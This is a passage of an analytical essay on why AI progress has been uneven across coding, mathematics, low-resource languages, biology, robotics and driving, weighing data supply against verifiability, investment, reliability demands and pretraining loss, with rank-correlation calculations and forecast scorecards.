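METR suggests that benchmarks may be easier to improve on through RL because they are easy to score, and that people may tend to build them where progress is about to happen. It adds that its benchmarks barely cover management or nursing. They represent coding and mathematics well, but they omit low-resource languages and include biology only as exam questions and robot arms only in simulation.

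The 2025 horizons are now long out of date. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. For other domains, the page still refers readers to the 2025 study. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still cited the study's figures for computer use in November 2026.

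*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives a reason to doubt those figures. Among tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1 per cent were easy for AI agents and 44.4 per cent were hard. Agents needed more steps for longer tasks, but they could fail short ones because they misread the screen or handled the controls badly. METR's shortcut relies on a much closer link between task length and success.

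*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results, which cover much longer software tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

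Performance can differ as much between a benchmark and real work as between two domains. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are close to the lower end of the range METR found for the gap between software and computer use.

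### Models that are good at one thing are usually good at others

The same models tend to do well across domains. Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category almost as well as its rank on one from the same category.

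The median rank correlations can be used to divide up the variation between models, if each score is the sum of independent general, domain-specific and test-specific parts. The general part, which is all that tests from different domains share, would account for 68 per cent of the variation. The domain part, which tests from the same domain also share, would add 11 per cent, leaving 21 per cent for the individual test and noise. These percentages are only rough, because medians of rank correlations are not exactly shares of variation.

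If a company doubled its stock of mathematical text and changed nothing else, its model should rise much more in the mathematics rankings than in the coding rankings. If models improved mostly in this way, correlations between domains would be low. The high correlations suggest that domain-specific data explain only a small part of why one model beats another, and that most of the difference comes from factors that help in every domain, such as more computation.

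The correlations are probably inflated, however. Some pairs of tests have only five models in common, and some tests include models released years apart. GPT-2, from 2019, will score below a model from 2025 on almost any test.

Correlations can also be high when the gaps between domains are large. If every model scored 40 points lower in Yoruba than in English, the correlation would be perfect. It would stay perfect if scores in one language rose twice as fast as in the other. The common factor therefore limits the possible explanations for differences between models, but it leaves claims about the level of performance and pace of progress in each domain largely untested.

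A common factor does not prove that a single underlying ability exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds, and in the contingent one, the gains in each domain could all come from data collected for that domain.

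The analysis found that one component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A much smaller component separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at operating tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models such as GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the weakness in mathematics was temporary, but not whether Anthropic removed it with mathematical training or with a better model overall.

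### Where progress accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in the pace of progress on four measures. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It repeatedly fitted the curves to earlier results and checked how well each predicted the next six months.

Progress accelerated on Epoch AI's general index, METR's software horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described all three best, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They appeared at about the same time as developers began to use more RL and more computation per answer, so the analysis cannot separate those causes.

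The exception was WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Its scores kept rising at a constant rate. Models get only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. Public code is no scarcer for WeirdML than for METR's software tasks, so the contrast is weak evidence that progress depended more on what models had practised than on the amount of public code. The evidence is weak because WeirdML had only a year of results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change reliably.

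The three measures that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up in the same way. It had no comparable data over time for proteins, robots or low-resource languages.

### An index of jobs rated by AI models

Benchmarks cover few of the things people do for a living. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, covers far more by having three AI models rate about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The models gave each task a score from 0 to 2 on each of four traits:

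- data abundance, or how much digital training data exists for the task;
- performance variance, or how much people differ in their skill at it;
- tacit knowledge, or how far it depends on know-how that people struggle to put into words;
- the algorithmic gap, or whether the human brain has a more efficient way of doing it.

Schaal averaged the four scores with equal weights, then averaged the tasks in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. Management, STEM and science jobs were rated the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. A job can have a high overall rating even if data for it is scarce. Erdil expected data to be especially scarce for management, which is at the top of Schaal's list.

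The index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier one by Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 and human raters to judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. Schaal takes this as evidence that the rating method is robust, since the two studies used very different instructions. But both had language models read the same descriptions of tasks, and neither measured whether AI could do them. The ratings could therefore agree because the raters share a mistaken belief, for example about plumbing.

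The rating instructions gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data, which Schaal acknowledges could have raised the scores of similar jobs. The ranking closely matches Erdil's predictions, but Schaal built the index from Erdil's theory, so the match is not an independent test of the theory. Schaal's scores are also negatively correlated with three well-known indices from before the era of large language models, which shows how much ratings of this kind can change within a few years.

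Schaal cites one result that is closer to an outcome, a correlation of more than 0.7 between Eloundou and colleagues' index and what people use Microsoft's Copilot for. But usage measures demand for help, not how well the model did the work. A researcher could test the role of data by fixing the data-abundance ratings now, having AI models attempt a sample of the tasks each year, and checking whether performance improves more on tasks with higher ratings.

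### Two forecasts and what happened

Two writers used data availability to make forecasts early enough to compare with later events. In December 2023, a post on Educating Silicon ranked applications by how much training data was available and how many errors users would tolerate. Under the post's rule of thumb, taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, halving the reducible part of a model's loss takes ten times the data. If errors fell in step with loss, making them 100,000 times rarer would take about 17 halvings, or about 10^17 times the data. According to the post, driving is likely to follow a similar law, though not this exact one, which is why the post places art long before self-driving cars.

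A year later, Erdil used the argument about data and evolution to list four kinds of work that AI should automate relatively early and a group of manual jobs that should take longer to automate.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Educating Silicon: tasks with plentiful data and tolerance for errors come before driving and robotic handling | Robots still fail at most household tasks, and Tesla's progress was slow | Right so far, but the order was already visible in 2023 |
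| Educating Silicon: models will soon deliberate before answering, without needing much more training data | OpenAI released o1 nine months later | Right |
| Educating Silicon: data will soon limit many domains more than computation does | True of robotics and much of biology, but RL with verifiers sped up coding and mathematics | Mixed |
| Erdil: reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, comes early | AI proved famous conjectures, but METR's staff rejected its designs for evaluations | Right for mathematics, mixed for AI research |
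| Erdil: software engineering comes early | The best SWE-bench Pro score more than tripled in eight months | Right, but an easy call by late 2024 |
| Erdil: digital art, music and novels come early | Benchmarks give no good measure of how much of this work AI has taken over | Not scored |
| Erdil: parts of senior management come early | METR's benchmarks leave out most of the skills | Not scored |
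| Erdil: mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later | General-purpose robots are still unreliable outside controlled settings | Right so far |

Neither writer gave dates for most of these forecasts, so "early" and "late" only describe an order. The verdicts also rest on test results and demonstrations, which are weaker evidence than counts of jobs or tasks that AI has taken over.

The forecasts did well, but most of their successes are weak evidence about the role of data. Someone who considered only how easily a computer can check the work would also have predicted faster progress in software and mathematics than in plumbing. Cases where a shortage of data and another consideration led to opposite predictions are a better test. Erdil named the lack of high-quality data as the only roadblock to automating research, and expected synthetic data and paid experts to overcome it. Educating Silicon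 expected deliberation to reduce errors without much new data. Both were right where they expected progress to outpace the supply of natural data.

### Ranking the five domains

A direct test of the data-availability model is to rank coding, mathematics, low-resource languages, biology and robotics by amount of natural data and by progress, then compare the two rankings. Ranks suit this test better than rates of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so a small rise in a score may reflect a large rise in ability, or the reverse. Ranking the domains still requires judgment, but it doesn't require a common unit for comparing gains in Yoruba with gains in mathematics.

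The ranking below is based on the amount of natural data closest to each task. The Swahili figure is the language's 0.008 per cent share of web text multiplied by the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text.

| Domain | Natural data | Data rank | Change from 2023 to late 2026 | Progress rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Over 680,000 tagged public projects in Python alone | 1 | From weak results on real software problems to 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified | 2 |
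| Mathematics | 279 billion tokens of web text | 2 | From failing school contests to proving the Riemann hypothesis | 1 |
| Low-resource languages | About 24 billion tokens of Swahili, less in many others | 3 | Yoruba exam scores nearly equal to English, but translation still behind | 3 |
| Biology | About 100,000 proteins with measured structures in 2021 | 4 | Little improvement by open models on unfamiliar complexes, and doubtful gains on cells | 5 |
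| Robotics | Almost none, since developers made most of the recordings to train AI | 5 | Several household challenges completed, but low reliability in homes | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a domain's two ranks and n is the number of domains. Four domains are out by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Biology is in last place partly because AlphaFold 2's great advance came before 2023. Anyone who gives more weight to Isomorphic Labs' results could reasonably put biology above robotics, which would raise ρ to 0.9.

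Changing the unit for a single domain can remove the relationship. Each row below changes the data ranking in one way and keeps the progress ranking the same.

| How the data are counted | Order of supply, largest first | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | Coding, mathematics, languages, biology, robotics | 0.8 |
| Mathematics by theorems in Lean's Mathlib | Coding, languages, mathematics, biology, robotics | 0.6 |
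| Robotics by years of YouTube video | Robotics, coding, mathematics, languages, biology | 0.3 |
| Biology by letters of DNA | Biology, coding, mathematics, languages, robotics | −0.1 |

Each of these alternatives has some basis. AlphaProof works in Lean, robot developers train on human video, and Evo 2 was trained on trillions of letters of DNA. The first row is the most sensible, because most video lacks motor commands and DNA provides little information about where a drug binds. But choosing it requires deciding which data are useful, and knowing where AI succeeded can bias that decision.

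Even a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence with only five domains. If data had no bearing on progress, all 120 possible orders of the domains would be equally likely. One order matches the data ranking exactly and one reverses it, so the probability of a perfect correlation in either direction is 2 in 120, or 1.7 per cent. Four more orders differ from an exact match by one swap of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9. These and their mirror images bring the probability of a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction to 10 in 120, or 8.3 per cent. For 0.8, the probability is 13.3 per cent. Only a perfect correlation therefore passes the usual two-sided 5 per cent test, and a correlation of 0.8 would need at least seven domains to pass.

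The calculation also wrongly treats the domains as independent. The same general-purpose models write code, prove theorems and answer questions in Yoruba, so improving those models can raise performance in three of the five domains at once.

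## Other explanations for uneven progress

Public code is plentiful, but code is also easy to test and valuable to AI companies, and failed attempts do little harm. Any of these factors could explain why AI got better at coding so quickly. Separating their effects from that of data supply requires cases where the explanations predict different results.

### Whether a computer can check the answer

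In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what counts as a good answer and if checking is fast, works on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank answers rather than just pass or fail them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's computer-vision team, made a similar argument that November. He argued that the environment where a model practises must let it start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one.

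Karpathy's three conditions fit the contrast between walking and handling objects. Training a robot to walk on a simulated floor meets all three, but training it to handle dishes in a real kitchen meets none, because somebody has to put the dishes back after every attempt and judge how well the robot did.

Verifiability and the data-availability model lead to different forecasts for law. Courts have published huge numbers of judgments, so a forecaster who counted text would expect rapid progress in legal argument. Narayanan suggests in Normal Tech that legal reasoning may lag because a model cannot write millions of arguments and find out immediately which ones are good. Formal mathematics has few human-written Lean proofs but a perfect checker, and the result there clearly favours verifiability. The evidence from law is less clear, partly because measuring progress in legal argument requires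 the same reliable way to judge arguments that training lacks.

Verifiability explains uneven progress in translation poorly. A translation into German is about as hard to check as one into Fijian, yet models are far better at German, and the amount of text in each language predicts the difference well.

Financial markets fit neither explanation well. Exchanges record enormous numbers of prices, and anyone can check a forecast by waiting a day. Yet Narayanan lists stock prices among the things that are hard for both people and AI to predict, and in the forecasting study described earlier, no method was detectably better than any other at predicting exchange rates. Traders act on any pattern they find, which tends to remove it. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so it allows for such cases, but a forecaster often doesn't know in advance which tasks those are.

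The two explanations also overlap. A checker lets developers turn computation into training examples, as they did with AlphaProof. Data still matters when answers can be checked, but verifiability largely determines where synthetic data can replace natural data.

### Data that companies buy

If AI companies collect data wherever they want progress, data and progress will rise together even though the decision to invest came before both. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, such as imitation websites where a model practises and a program scores it. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models to build financial spreadsheets. Banks seldom publish such spreadsheets,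 so OpenAI was creating training data that was otherwise scarce.

The same thing happened in robotics in 2026. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of gripper recordings would take about 50 people a year of full-time work, not counting the time between recordings. The recordings did make the robots better, but they existed because the company had already chosen the skill. Someone who later compared data with progress in household robots would see that the data came first, and might overlook that choice and conclude that the supply of data had determined where AI advanced.

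Today's AI companies cannot have created the supply of code or protein structures, because GitHub opened in 2008 and biologists began archiving protein structures in 1971. Reverse causation is therefore a weak explanation for coding's early advantage, though it is a strong one for recent gains in robotics and office work.

A skill with plentiful natural data that no company is trying to improve would help separate the effect of investment from that of data. WeirdML, the benchmark on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, comes close to measuring such a skill. The steady progress on it favours investment as the explanation, but only weakly, because it is a single benchmark with a short history.

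Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa, reflects which tasks researchers choose to study. He divides tasks into four groups, according to whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as reading undeciphered scripts. That leaves the two groups that fit the paradox. Similar selection could bias the evidence for the data-availability model. If researchers abandon fields where plentiful data brought no progress, later comparisons will omit those fields, and the relationship between data and progress will look stronger than it is.

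Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is data progress. This supports the importance of data but weakens the case for natural data, because he includes data that companies commission. He compares buying expert examples to building the expert systems of the 1980s, for which engineers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. On this view, having to buy each skill separately is a sign that models still learn inefficiently, and progress should follow spending on data.

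On a more optimistic reading of the same facts, a company could automate a large part of the economy one skill at a time by spotting each missing skill, buying data for it and training it into the next model. This would be much cheaper if each new skill needed less data than the last. There is some evidence for this in robotics, where a well-trained general model can learn an additional task from about nine hours of recordings.

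Other evidence suggests that algorithms contributed more than Millidge claims. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency to specific changes in models and training methods. An earlier study had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of only about three for data and everything else. This seems to contradict the experiment in which newer text saved far more computation than newer designs. But that experiment measured test scores, while Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of text. Well-chosen training text may raise test scores without reducing loss much.

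In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026), who ran that experiment, also warn against dismissing new designs. They think the main benefit of these designs was to make much larger training runs possible, by preventing failures that appear only at scale and reducing the memory models need. Experiments on small models largely miss that benefit.

### Driving, where mistakes are expensive

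Driving data is plentiful, and companies have spent billions of dollars on self-driving cars over more than a decade, yet progress was slow. One explanation is that a product becomes useful only when its errors are rare enough, and errors must be far rarer in driving than in drawing or writing.

In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy called the work of making a system reliable a "march of nines", in which each additional nine takes about the same effort. A car that handles 90 per cent of situations has one nine, and one that handles 99.999 per cent has five. If he is right, a demonstration that works nine times in ten has taken only about a fifth of the effort needed to reach five nines.

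High standards also increase the amount of data needed for testing. Suppose a driving system causes one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for American drivers. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then

P = e^(−n / 100,000,000)

A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers by this measure.

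Mathematics shows why a high standard doesn't always slow progress. A proof has to be perfect, but the proof checker Lean can easily reject failed attempts and identify a correct one. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore has a 63 per cent chance of producing a verified proof within 1,000 tries. A self-driving car can't discard a failed attempt that ends in a collision. A high standard should therefore slow progress most where nobody can filter out mistakes before they do harm.

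Waymo and Tesla face the same standard, so comparing them gives a better test of the role of data. By October 2025, Tesla's customers had driven about 6 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. That was about 47 times the 127 million miles Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of September. Neither count covers all of the company's data, because Tesla can also record ordinary human driving and Waymo has driven many more miles with safety drivers and in simulation. Still, Tesla had by far the larger supply of recordings from real roads.

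Waymo was nevertheless ahead. Its driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several cities, and it reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. Tesla required its customers to be ready to take over, and had a safety monitor in each of its taxis in Austin. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, while Tesla had just begun to carry some passengers without a monitor.

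Their methods differ in ways that probably explain much of this. Tesla relies on cameras, trains its software on driving from its customers' cars, and aims to make it work almost anywhere. Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and operates in areas it has mapped in detail. Lidar gives Waymo's software distances that Tesla's has to infer, and a wrist camera similarly helped a robot fit a peg into a hole with less clearance. Limiting where the cars operate also reduces the variety of situations they face, as working in a warehouse does for robots.

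Waymo's lead over Tesla is evidence against ranking their progress by recorded miles alone, although Tesla was attempting the broader task. More miles may still help, since Tesla's own software improved as its recordings accumulated. The need for high reliability doesn't explain Waymo's lead, but it does explain why both companies took so long, including the slow improvement that METR measured in Tesla's software.

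### Pretraining loss and capability

Better algorithms and more computation cannot by themselves explain why a model translates better into German than into Fijian, because it learned both languages in the same training run. They more plausibly explain how fast capability rises over time. Until recently, outsiders had little evidence about how much the leading companies' pretraining had improved.

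In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal model (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically gives the correct next token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year at first, and then by about 17 per cent a year. Depending on how METR fits the trend, the later rate is roughly four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

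The flat part of the record is the more useful evidence on progress from 2023 to 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's base model was little better than GPT-4's, which was almost three years older. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later training and from reasoning. The sample consists of code, and scores on coding benchmarks rose sharply over the same period. If the record is accurate, OpenAI's models became much better at programming while their ability to predict code hardly changed.

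Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. The record on Epoch AI's capability index then reached 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. Pretraining loss therefore does not reflect the stage in which models practise with verifiers, or any data that companies buy for it.

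Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model will have an 11 per cent higher loss per token. For a loss of 0.5, that would hide about two and a half years of improvement at the old rate. The sample of code is also small.

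The refitted scaling law for web text cannot account for the steep fall in the record. For a model with a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the law's terms for limited size and limited data add up to only about 0.07, so even an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would gain less than half of what OpenAI's models have recently gained in a year. The law's constants come from much smaller models and a different kind of text, so they may not apply. If they are roughly right, OpenAI must have changed its methods or the contents of its training data, as well as the scale.

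A change in the training data is quite possible. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that still improve pretraining. More code, or code more like OpenAI's, would lower the loss on this sample without necessarily helping in other domains.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers an explanation based on methods and computing power. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then quickly use computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. This explanation fits the timing of the break, but gw doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

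OpenAI's chart cannot be used to decide between these accounts because it plots loss only against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation. Testing the data-availability model would also require a company to publish its loss on several kinds of text, such as Python, Lean and Yoruba, with the amount of each in the training data.

Even with those figures, the effects of algorithms and computation would be difficult to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one using 100,000 times as much computation, so most of its benefit would appear only after a company had bought more chips.

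Faster progress in pretraining has also not produced an obvious jump in capability. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores could rise for reasons that loss does not measure. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and the two companies used different text.

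Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among reasoning models with downloadable parameters, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). This suggests that about half of these models' progress would have continued without any improvement in predicting text. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

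### Plentiful images and simple mistakes

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity’s First Exam* that simple visual tasks still cause most of the mistakes AI models make on a test designed to be easy for people. Both the data-availability model and verifiability would suggest that AI models should be good at these tasks, because images are among the most plentiful data on the web and a program can check the answers to many questions about them.

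The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Models must, for example, count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

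These results are better evidence of where models fail than of how often they fail. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so difficult cases are far more common in the test than in ordinary use. The share of visual mistakes also depends on how many questions include pictures.

A defender of the data-availability model could reply that the relevant data are scarce. A caption on a photograph of a café might read "coffee with friends", but it will hardly ever give the number of mugs without steam. This reply is plausible, and it resembles the argument that YouTube videos are a poor substitute for data on motor commands. But the defender again risks deciding which data are relevant only after seeing where models fail. A fair test would be to count the captions that give numbers, colours and positions, then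 use those counts to predict which visual questions models will get wrong.

How a model receives and inspects images may matter as much as how many it was trained on. This could explain the small benefit of reasoning, since a model that misses a mug when it first processes an image cannot find it by thinking for longer about its faulty description. In the robot experiments described earlier, a simple pointing tool greatly helped Claude Mythos Preview without any new training.

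### Which explanation fits which case

In the table, "yes" means that someone relying on that explanation alone would have expected the result. The entries are judgments, and several would change with a different measure of data or effort.

| Result | Supply of natural data | Easy checking | Investment | Required reliability | Methods and computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding improved quickly after 2023, though public code grew slowly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
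| AI proved famous conjectures in Lean, where human proofs are scarce | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Models translate much better into German than into Fijian | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Open models misplace small molecules in unfamiliar protein complexes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Simulation works better for walking than for handling objects | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Driving took much longer than computer-generated art, despite many recordings | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
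| Waymo went driverless before Tesla with far fewer recorded miles | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Models still make simple mistakes about pictures | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Market prices remain hard to predict | No | No | No | No | No |
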